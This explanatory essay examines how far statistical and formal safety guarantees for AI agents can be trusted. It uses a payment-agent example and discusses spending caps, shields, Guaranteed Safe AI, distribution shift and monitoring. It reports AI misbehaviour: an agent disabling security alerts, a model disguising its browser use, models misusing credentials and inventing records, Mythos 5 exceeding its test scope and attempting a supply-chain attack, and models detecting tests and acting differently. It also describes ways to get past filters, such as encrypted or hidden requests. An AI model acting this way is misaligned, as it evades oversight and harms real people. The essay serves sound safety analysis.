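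The certificate also gives a weaker guarantee than its small numbers suggest, because it limits the probability of each forbidden text separately. The violation probability is the sum over all forbidden texts, so with a ceiling of 10⁻⁵ per text, the bound on the total reaches 100% at 100,000 texts. A single harmful answer has 131,072 versions if 17 of its words each have one synonym.

Emde and colleagues call the sum intractable and measure the domain certificate on a finite sample of forbidden texts. In their example, a system handles ten requests a second and is allowed one out-of-domain answer from that sample a year, and they recommend a ceiling of about 10⁻⁹. At 315 million requests a year, that ceiling is low enough for a single text, which would appear at most 0.3 times a year on average. For a sample of 1,000 texts, it allows up to 315 appearances a year on average.

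### Harm within the topic

The guide recognises the vocabulary and style of a topic, but it is too small to judge whether an answer is right. "Take 5 mg" and "take 50 mg" look almost equally typical of medical text, so both have loose ceilings, even if one dose would kill the patient. Emde and colleagues say that the guide might not distinguish similar sentences with opposite meanings, and that the method can therefore probably "shush" a model but not "align" it.

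Because the guide ignores the prompt, attackers can't use the prompt to manipulate it, but the guide also can't check whether an answer fits the question. In the paper's example, a tax chatbot may correctly answer "Once a year" when someone asks how often a tax report is due, but the guide would also accept that answer if the user had asked how often to shower.

The certificate is nearly useless for the payment agent. "Approve" is what the agent should write about a genuine invoice, so any ceiling low enough to prevent fraud would also stop legitimate payments. The harm depends on what the payment system does with the word, which the company can limit directly.

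### A spending cap

Suppose the company puts a small program, a *gate*, between the agent and the bank. The gate blocks any payment above €5,000 and any payment that would take the day's total above €20,000. If a payment cannot lose more than its own amount, then

daily loss ≤ total paid that day ≤ €20,000,

whatever the invoices say and whatever the model writes. Nobody has to list the ways in which the agent can fail. Without the gate, policy B's expected daily loss was €500,000. The daily cap alone gives the €20,000 bound. The cap per payment limits a single error to €5,000 and forces a thief to make at least four payments, which gives staff more chances to notice.

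The daily cap also blocks legitimate payments. If the company's 10,000 daily payments average €1,000, the agent can make only about 20 of them before reaching the cap, and people would have to approve the other 99.8%.

A *permission list* of accounts that a person has verified makes the gate more practical. The company could apply both caps only to payments to accounts that aren't on the list. If 15 payments a day go to unlisted accounts and average €1,000, they total €15,000 and usually pass. But the €20,000 bound then covers only money sent to unlisted accounts. Preventing the agent from paying a listed supplier twice requires a separate rule, such as one payment per purchase order. The caps also don't limit payments to a fraudster who gets an account onto the list.

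The proof assumes that the company's systems give the agent no other route to the money and no way to change the caps. If ten copies of the agent each have their own gate, the bound is €200,000. Even with a shared gate, two copies can each spend the same remaining €5,000 unless the gate handles requests one at a time. The bound also counts only money paid out, so it excludes late fees on blocked invoices and any leak of confidential data by the agent. An attacker could also exploit the cap by submitting enough small invoices each morning to exhaust it.

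### Shields and the time of a check

A *shield* applies more detailed rules to each proposed action, then blocks or replaces the ones that break them. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reviews several. AgentSpec, a small language for writing such rules, prevented over 90% of unsafe executions by coding agents. Agent-C uses formal logic to express rules about the order of actions and a solver to enforce them as the model generates its output. On retail and airline tasks, the agent never broke the written rules, but it can still cause harm that the rules don't mention.

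*Control barrier functions* replace a robot's unsafe command with the nearest one that keeps the robot within a safe region. Their guarantee weakens when assumptions about the environment fail. Shields for agents trained by reinforcement learning require knowledge of how actions affect safety. Bensalem and colleagues say this knowledge is not available for language model agents.

They also argue that no check confined to one layer of an agent can certify the agent as safe, because the necessary information becomes available at different times. In their example, a caregiver tells a robot to visit Rooms 12, 15 and 18. A check of the plan can confirm that it follows the instruction and house rules. Only an observation of the building shows that Room 15 is closed for a clinical procedure, and only a check during movement can respond to a resident who steps into the corridor. A payment agent has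 the same problem if a supplier's bank details change after the agent has planned the payment, or if another copy of the agent pays the invoice first.

They therefore propose three layers, which check the plan, the current situation and the execution. If the layers succeed with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, the union bound gives

P(safe) ≥ p₁ + p₂ + p₃ − 2.

If three layers each work with 99% probability, all three work with at least 97% probability, even if their failures are related. Bensalem and colleagues also give a supposedly tighter bound, which adds back the probability that each pair of layers fails together. This bound is wrong when all three can fail at once. If a single fault disables all three layers 1% of the time and they never fail otherwise, the formula gives 100%, but the true figure is 99%. A language model shared by several layers could cause such a fault.

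The argument about timing is convincing, although it partly depends on counting a single program that checks at all three stages as three layers. It also concerns whether an action is right, whereas the spending cap guarantees only that wrong payments cannot cost more than €20,000 a day. The gate can enforce that limit using only the payment amounts.

The layer probabilities are also hard to obtain. Bensalem and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can derive them analytically for language model agents. A company would have to estimate them from test runs, and those estimates would be subject to the problems of dependent steps and model updates described earlier.

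### Choosing a chain of agents

Many tasks pass through several agents, and a company may be able to choose between different chains of agents. Hard caps on losses add up, so if one agent can lose at most €20,000 a day and another €10,000, together they can lose at most €30,000 a day. Without caps, the company has to compare chains by their loss distributions.

In *Composing Agents to Minimize Worst-case Risk*, Shabadi and Alur (2025) represent the possible chains of agents as a graph in which each edge is an agent and each path from start to finish is a chain. The loss of a chain is the largest loss of any agent in it. They define "worst-case risk" as the VaR of that loss at rate α. Unlike the spending cap, this measure requires a distribution over inputs and allows larger losses in a fraction α of cases.

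Testing every chain is slow because the number of chains can grow exponentially with the number of agents. Their algorithm instead uses risk allocation, giving each agent i in a chain a share αᵢ of the total α. By the union bound,

VaR_α(largest loss) ≤ the largest of the VaR_αᵢ(Lᵢ).

The algorithm works through the graph from the start. At each point, it stores the best chain so far for each of a fixed number of possible shares of α, so the computation grows only polynomially with the size of the graph.

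The algorithm found the best chain in all four simulated control tasks. In one, a player with limited battery power carries boxes between rooms, and the loss is the longest time the player holds a box. At α = 10%, the algorithm's bound was 176 time steps, compared with 175 from testing each chain directly. In a task with eight agents in a row, the algorithm gave one agent 23% of the risk budget and another none.

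The proven guarantee is much weaker than these results. It allows for a sampling error that grows with the number of points in the graph. For the eight-agent task, with 13 points, 10,000 samples and a certificate error of 5%, the sampling error is 39 percentage points. The theorem therefore guarantees only that the estimate is at least the 51% quantile of the loss, not the target 90% quantile. Reducing the sampling error to one percentage point would take about 15 million samples.

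The bound is close to the true VaR only if the agents' losses are nearly independent. Shabadi and Alur note that the losses are not independent when one agent finishes safely but leaves the next in a position from which it can't be safe. They have not tested the method on language model agents, whose losses may have to be scored by human or AI judges.

### Guaranteed safe AI

The spending cap is a very simple case of a more ambitious idea. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose that a powerful AI system should come with a quantitative safety guarantee built from three components:

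- A *world model* describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings.
- A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable.
- A *verifier* produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

In the payment gate's world model, money leaves only through the gate and no payment loses more than its amount. The specification is a daily loss of at most €20,000, and the verifier proves that the gate's code enforces this limit. More ambitious versions replace these simple facts with a model of a power grid or a factory. The guarantee may be a proof that the system never breaks the specification, an upper bound on the probability that it does, or an estimate of such a bound that becomes correct with enough computing time.

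The case for this approach starts from the limits of testing. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that a developer can hide a backdoor that is cryptographically hard to detect without the trigger. Even without sabotage, users got round ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release, despite months of evaluation. An advanced system might also recognise when it is being tested and behave differently, and widespread use of AI will create situations that no test included. Bridge engineers faced a similar problem. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but better theory later reduced the failure rate to under 0.4% per decade.

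Nora Ammann, a co-author of the proposal, writes in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a proof also has practical advantages. Developers can reuse a world model and specification for later AI systems, and parties who distrust each other can check the same proof. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists guaranteed safety by design among its priorities but acknowledges that suitable world models "remain challenging to construct".

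### Can anyone model the world well enough?

Critics focus on that difficulty. Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that physics, chemistry and biology are far from having complete sets of symbolic rules, and that even with such rules nobody could collect accurate enough data on initial conditions. His example is the Perseverance Mars lander, whose guarantee covered the correct running of its software but not the landing.

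In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds says the framework moves the problem without solving it, because someone still has to show that the world model matches reality. He would prefer researchers to spend the time analysing specific threats directly. He also says that even a small language model has far too many parameters for existing verification tools.

The objection about parameters doesn't apply to designs that check a system's outputs instead of its internal workings, such as the payment gate. Ammann replies that the world model has to be *sound* but not exact. For example, a model can correctly put a temperature below 50 degrees without predicting its exact value. As with an uncertainty set, the designer can widen the range until it safely includes the truth, though this means rejecting some harmless actions.

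Ammann applies this to the safety of synthetic DNA. To guarantee that a virus can't infect people, one could model how each of its proteins interacts with each protein on the surface of human cells, and reject the virus if any pair might let it in. This would also rule out some useful gene therapies. Hatfield-Dodds thinks a similar proposal, that DNA synthesis machines should prove their products safe, is about "a thousand years of progress in microbiology" away. They disagree about whether biologists know enough to be sure that such a model includes every dangerous mechanism, and making the model more cautious about known mechanisms does not help with unknown ones.

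Ammann's other reply is to plan for errors in the model. A monitor can compare observations with the model's predictions and switch to a simpler, trusted backup controller when they don't match. The verifier then only has to show that, over the next few steps, the advanced system will stay in a state from which the backup can recover. The company could do something similar by delaying each payment for a day so that staff can cancel it. But the monitor has to detect the problem before the damage becomes irreversible.

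Ammann accepts that the approach doesn't suit problems that depend on what particular people do, or chatbots, because natural language is too open. It suits power grids, supply chains and other areas with well-established science. A critic who commented on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* objects that advocates argue guarantees are necessary because general AI is dangerous, but use closed, well-understood domains to argue that they are feasible. This is a fair criticism of the programme's broadest claims, though it does not reduce the value of a guarantee for a power grid.

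The optimists' case is stronger on the effort that proofs require. An advocate commenting on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* predicted that AI would reach human PhD level at theorem proving by 2026. Ammann reports that AI systems' success rate on miniF2F, a benchmark of formal mathematics problems, rose from 26% to 63% in a year. Dickson accepts that AI will probably help with proofs, but argues that many of the greatest challenges lie in modelling and specification.

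### What the programme had delivered by 2026

The largest test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme run by the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). It began in mid-2024 under David Dalrymple, the proposal's first author, and is due to end in 2027. It originally aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical areas under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should act only through verified *gatekeepers*.

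ARIA has since narrowed the programme. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple says he cancelled a competition to fund specialised AI because he expected general models to acquire most of the necessary skills anyway. ARIA moved the competition's £18 million to software tools for modelling and proof, and later dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that "high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". Ammann, who now directs the programme, writes in the May 2026 version of its thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The first applications will be in cybersecurity.

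The programme's most concrete published result outside software is a modest one from pharmaceutical supply chains, where a team interviewed more than 80 professionals, built mathematical models of their processes and identified promising uses. ARIA's page, last updated in mid-2026, lists no AI system in use with a proven safety bound.

Verified software has a better record. In an earlier US military research programme, formally verified components withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a helicopter. The effort of writing the proofs used to grow too quickly with the size of the software, and the new tools are meant to let AI write them. Dalrymple's leading candidate for a demonstration is a verified firewall for the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control.

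A company could use the same methods to prove that its payment gate never lets more than €20,000 through in a day. The company would still have to choose the limit and block every other way to access its money.

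## Whether the guarantees hold when failures cannot be listed in advance

A spending cap limits only the money lost through one gate. An agent that answers customers, writes software or handles confidential files can also do harm in ways its developers never considered. Bensalem and colleagues argue that testing alone cannot provide the assurance needed for safety-critical uses, because nobody can list an agent's possible failures at design time.

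Statistical guarantees do not require such a list. The rule of three counts failures of every kind, including kinds that nobody predicted. But applying a certified rate to real use requires an argument with five premises:

1. Future inputs resemble the tested ones.
2. The judge recognises every severe failure.
3. The system behaves in use as it did under test.
4. Nobody adapts inputs to the guarantee.
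5. The loss from a failure is bounded or measurable.

Conclusion: the certified rate holds in use.

If the premises are true, the conclusion holds except with probability δ, the certificate error. Anyone who doubts the conclusion therefore has to doubt a premise.

### Inputs that resemble the tested ones

In *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, Shen (2026) tested a confidence filter on a different set of questions from the one used to calibrate it. Small models answered multiple-choice questions and stated their confidence as a number up to 100, and the filter released answers above a threshold. Shen set the thresholds on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, so that at most 20% of released answers would be wrong. When the same thresholds were applied to TruthfulQA, whose questions tend to elicit common misconceptions, all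 five models in this test exceeded the 20% limit by 1.3 to 30.6 percentage points, and about half of the worst model's released answers were wrong.

That model had not qualified for a statistical certificate on ARC either, nor had two of the others. The two that had qualified exceeded the limit by 1.3 and 10.8 points. The filter failed because the models' stated confidence hardly changed with the questions. Median confidence was between 80% and 100% for every model on both sets, while the accuracy of one certified model, Qwen2.5-7B, fell from 87.9% to 69.2%, and the threshold still released 99.8% of its answers.

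Kotte found the same problem in 14 of 16 moves between datasets. Adjusting the threshold after each answer did not help at any of the seven step sizes tested.

A test can also differ from real use in ways that are hard to notice. Shen found that the correct answer came first in all 817 questions of the TruthfulQA version used in the study. A program that always picked the first option would have made no errors, and its error rate would have been below 0.4% by the rule of three. After Shen shuffled the options, the same program was right only 24.8% of the time.

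The best reply is that a company can recalibrate on the new inputs, and that a sound procedure will not issue a certificate when the target cannot be met. When Shen calibrated on TruthfulQA itself, only one of 11 models received a certificate. It answered 43.6% of the test questions and got 14.2% of those wrong, within the limit. Kotte also ran an anytime-valid monitor that received the right answer to every question, including those the filter withheld. It correctly certified none of the 16 moves. Gradual change is easier to handle. When the data drifted over time, adjusting the threshold cut violations from 60% to 4%.

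Ordinary traffic may also change less than these experiments suggest. Williams and colleagues used public conversations from 2023 and 2024 to predict how often much newer models would misbehave. Their predictions were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 when they used recent private conversations. They also found that misbehaviour rates often varied more while a single model was in use than from one model to the next, although updates to the model's standing instructions may explain part of this.

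A company can allow for errors of this size by certifying a rate several times lower than it needs. But these results concern behaviours that occur often enough to be counted. A shift of 0.01 nats, too small to notice in the traffic, can multiply a one-in-a-million failure rate by nearly 1,600.

### Failures nobody listed and failures nobody recognises

Sampling can bound the failure rate even when the list of possible failures is incomplete. Suppose the accounts department counts a payment as a failure whenever the company loses more than €500 on it, whatever the cause. If a fraudster invents a new trick, the reviewers will count the resulting losses even if they have never heard of the trick. Now suppose the agent has 1,000 unknown weaknesses, each of which causes one failure per billion payments, so that together they cause one per million. A test of several million payments can bound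 that total, even though most of the weaknesses never appear in it.

The guarantee does not hold if the judge fails to recognise unlisted failures in the sample. Suppose that in one payment in 1,000 the agent copies confidential contract terms into the payment reference, but the reviewers check only the amount and the recipient. A sample of 300,000 payments contains about 300 of these leaks. The reviewers pass them all, and the company certifies a failure rate below one in 100,000. A larger sample would lower the certified rate further without exposing the leaks.

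If a judge is known to catch a share s of failures and detects none in n trials, the upper bound on the true failure rate is about 3/(sn). Reaching the same bound with a judge that catches 90% of failures takes only 11% more trials than with a perfect one. For a kind of failure that nobody has defined, s may be zero, and then no number of trials can bound its rate.

A different problem is that false alarms can inflate the estimated failure rate. Suppose the true failure rate is 10⁻⁵ and the judge wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless outputs. A million outputs would then contain about 10 real failures and produce about 1,000 false alarms. Counting every flag as a failure would give a rate of 0.101%, about 100 times too high.

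Subtracting the expected false alarms works only if the company knows the judge's error rate very precisely. An uncertainty of 0.001 percentage points is as large as the failure rate, and reducing the standard error to that level takes about 10 million outputs known to be harmless. Having people check all 1,010 flagged outputs takes far less work. This removes the false alarms if the reviewers are accurate, but it does not recover failures the judge missed.

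Real agents have failed in ways that would be hard to list in advance. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes an agent that disabled security alerts because it interpreted a user's instruction not to send Slack messages as covering monitoring notifications. Disabling alerts also removes evidence that a judge might need. Bensalem and colleagues cite a system that writes down rules for an agent's behaviour and checks them during use. It detected 5.2 to 6.8 minor violations per session that systems without such rules missed.

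An accurate forecast does not prove that the AI graders are good. Williams and colleagues used the same graders before and after each release, so if the graders overlooked some kind of failure, it would be missing from both the forecast and the observed rate, and the two could still agree.

Developers can, however, search for failures they have not yet defined. A retrospective test showed that auditing replayed conversations automatically would have revealed, before release, that GPT-5.1 was using its browser as a calculator and disguising this. Williams and colleagues consider this limited evidence because it concerns one fairly common behaviour. OpenAI also gives AI auditors large amounts of computing power to provoke misbehaviour, and turns their findings into permanent tests. The auditors have caught models using other people's credentials and inventing records to replace lost ones. Each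 discovery adds to the failures the judge can recognise, but doesn't bound the rate of undiscovered failures.

### Behaviour under test and in use

Unlike a drone's motor, a language model can pick up signs from its input that it is being tested. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. According to a Chinese news report on AISI's findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), in 96% of runs in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be under evaluation.

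The test therefore contained very few runs in which the model showed no suspicion. The figure does not show that the model concluded it was being tested or acted differently as a result, and it does not measure how often the model has the same suspicion in real use. If the model would have acted the same way without the suspicion, the suspicion does not affect the certificate.

Suppose a model fails in one of every 1,000 runs in which it does not suspect a test, and never fails when it suspects one. If it suspects a test in 96% of test runs but only 5% of real tasks, its failure rate is 4 in 100,000 in testing and 95 in 100,000 in use, about 24 times as high. An auditor could count only the 4% of test runs in which the model does not suspect a test, but certifying a failure rate of one in a million would then take about 75 million test runs instead of three million. The auditor would also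 have to assume that the model's written reasoning reveals every suspicion and that the counted runs are otherwise typical.

Models can distinguish many tests from real use. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own work, it labelled 99–100% of those from standard tests as evaluations, compared with 5.4% of real conversations.

There is less evidence about whether recognising a test changes what a model does. The blogger cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, discusses a more direct measure from Anthropic's report on Mythos 5.2. Investigators with tools for reading the model's internal state found that treating the situation as a test affected a concrete choice in 43% of audit records, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. But cheema objects that Anthropic says little or nothing about the direction or size of the effect,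 and readers need both to correct a measured failure rate.

It is not obvious whether tests overstate or understate how often a model will fail in production. OpenAI found that, for models that reasoned a lot about how they were being assessed, tests overstated how often the models ignored warnings in comparable production settings.

An accident during an AISI test in July 2026 shows another way beliefs about testing can matter. AISI had asked an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, and left it connected to the internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, then recreated the exercise in simulation.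 The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people.

If a model can mistake real people for part of a test, believing it is in a test does not excuse its bad behaviour there. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend treating bad behaviour in tests as important evidence, even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Good behaviour by a model that suspects a test is weaker evidence, because the model might behave worse if it did not suspect one.

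The most promising response is to make tests harder to recognise, for example by replaying real conversations. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of these replays as evaluations, almost the same share as for real conversations.

This success may not last. OpenAI warns that a test environment that seems realistic to one generation of models may seem obviously artificial to the next. OpenAI did find that models with better test scores generally behaved better in production. That supports using tests to choose between models, but a certificate is valid only if the failure rate measured in tests also holds in production.

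### Inputs chosen to defeat the guarantee

A certified failure rate is an average over the inputs that people happened to send. An attacker can raise the rate by deliberately sending inputs that were rare in that sample. Suppose that under policy B, one invoice in 2,000 has a feature that always fools the payment agent. A fraudster who submits varied invoices at random has a 50% chance of finding that feature within about 1,400 attempts, and can then use it in every invoice. If the fraudster adds 100 of these a day to the usual 10,000 invoices, the failure rate rises from 0.05% to about 1%.

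The certified rate therefore indicates how long a blind search for a failure would take, but it does not limit how often failures happen once an attacker has found one. Even at a rate of one in a million, about 690,000 automated attempts give an attacker an even chance of finding a failure. Attackers can also search more efficiently, because simple rewording can raise the risk of a harmful answer considerably.

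People can defeat a filter without malicious intent. Suppose a filter wrongly releases 1% of bad payment requests, and an employee rewords a rejected request and resubmits it. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of ten attempts passes is 9.6%. The company calibrated its filter on single requests, so its certificate does not cover repeated attempts.

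A UK government announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, states that AISI could bypass the safeguards of every system it tested. Better safeguards do make attacks take longer, however. The time AISI's testers needed to find a general way around a model's safety rules rose about 40 times between model generations, from minutes to several hours.

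There are theoretical reasons to expect filters to leave gaps. A filter usually has much less computing power than the model it protects, because otherwise checking a request would take as much computation as answering it. In principle, an attacker can encrypt a request so that the model has enough computing power to decode it but the filter does not. If the encryption is secure, the filter cannot distinguish a harmful request from a harmless one, so it has to block both or allow both. Blocking everything that looks encrypted does not fully solve the problem, because an attacker can hide a message in ordinary-looking text.

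Agents that write software face a further limit. By Rice's theorem, no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether running it will have a given effect. A filter that never approves a harmful program must therefore reject some harmless ones.

These arguments rule out a perfect filter, but not one that stops most attacks, nor defences that work without recognising an attack, such as a spending cap. The company can also limit the number of attempts. If it suspends a supplier after three rejected invoices, the fraudster in the example needs about 460 supplier accounts for an even chance of success. The protection this gives depends on how hard it is to open an account, which the company can control more easily than it can predict new tricks.

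### Harms that nobody can price or undo

A chance constraint requires only that the judge can label an outcome as a failure, so it remains valid even if the loss has no upper limit. Guarantees about averages and tail averages need more than that label. Kotte's filters, for example, require losses between 0 and 1, a scale on which a wrong trivia answer and a wrong medication in a clinical note can both score 1.

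Averages are also a poor guide to losses that a company cannot recover from. Suppose an agent earns €1,000 a day but has a one-in-10,000 chance each day of causing a €5 million loss that closes the company. The agent gains €500 a day on average, but the company has a 31% chance of closing within ten years.

Irreversible harm also takes away the chance to learn from failures. If the payment agent pays a supplier twice, the company can recover the money, repair the agent and test it again. It cannot do this when the first observed failure is a catastrophe, so it needs all its evidence beforehand.

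Other harms keep growing after the review ends. A stolen password may cause no loss by the 90-day review, when the accounts department marks the case as clean, and then let an attacker into the company's systems six months later. In the AISI incident, Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that other people will install. The loss from such an attack depends on who installs the software and how long the tampering goes unnoticed, so nobody can name a reliable maximum.

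In practice, a company can count dangerous actions instead of putting a value on the harm they cause, as with the 9 of 43 runs in which Mythos 5 exceeded its scope. It could similarly treat any use of credentials outside the assigned task as a severe failure. Such actions are more common than the disasters they might cause, so their rate is easier to measure. But limiting them helps only if the disaster cannot happen without one of the listed actions, so the company again needs a complete list. It can also require a person's approval for clearly irreversible actions, such as deleting the only copy of a file.

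### The best evidence available, or false assurance

Defenders of conditional guarantees can point out that relying on a benchmark score or an expert's judgement also requires assuming that the test resembled real use and that the judge was competent. A certificate at least makes these assumptions explicit, and the procedure can withhold one. When Shen lowered the error limit from 20% to 10%, none of the 22 combinations of model and dataset qualified. Shen regards this result as useful information because it returns the decision to a person.

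Bensalem and colleagues go further by having the system check some of its own assumptions. One layer of their design compares the agent's surroundings with the conditions for which engineers certified it. Outside those conditions, the later guarantees no longer apply, and the system must restrict its plan or hand control to a person. They acknowledge that keeping such guarantees valid as conditions drift is still an unsolved problem.

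The case against is that people tend to remember the number and forget its conditions. Suppose a company has certified a failure rate of one in a million but believes there is a 1% chance that some premise is false, in which case the rate would be one in 1,000. Its overall probability of failure per decision is then

0.99 × 10⁻⁶ + 0.01 × 10⁻³ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁵,

or 11 times the certified rate. The certificate error δ does not include this risk, and running more trials of the same kind does not reduce it.

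The objection is much weaker for moderate rates. If the certified rate is 1% and a false premise would raise it to 10%, the same 1% chance that the premise is false brings the overall rate to only about 1.1%. A conditional guarantee at that level can be the best evidence a company has. At a certified rate of one in a million, the overall rate depends mainly on whether the premises hold, so presenting the certified rate alone does give false assurance.

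### What monitoring after release can check

Records from real use can test some of the premises directly.

| Premise | What monitoring can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs resemble the tested ones | Changes in the mix of inputs and in common failures | Small shifts that greatly increase very rare failures |
| The judge recognises every severe failure | Missed failures, through complaints and human review of outputs the judge passed | Harm that neither customers nor reviewers recognise |
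| The system behaves as it did under test | A gap between the tested and observed failure rates | Failures too rare to count, or that only appear when the system expects no monitoring |
| Nobody adapts inputs to the guarantee | Repeated attempts and clusters of similar failures | An attack that succeeds before any pattern appears |
| Losses are bounded or measurable | The size of past losses | The largest future loss |

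Monitoring is most useful for checking whether inputs and behaviour match those in the test, because the company can apply the same judge to both. Checking the judge requires people to review outputs that it passed. If they examine 3,000 of these at random and find no failures, they can be 95% confident that the rate of missed failures is below 0.1%. That bound is useful if the tolerated failure rate is 1%, but far too weak if it is one in a million.

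To confirm a failure rate of one in a million, the payment agent must also run for 300 days without a failure, and customers bear the risk during that time.

OpenAI notes that monitors may miss misbehaviour, and that safeguards which block an action also hide what the model would have done without them. Companies now commonly use one AI system to review another's actions and written reasoning. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties this review depends on are weakening, some faster than AISI had anticipated. Detected failures could therefore fall because the agent has become safer or because its failures have become harder to detect.
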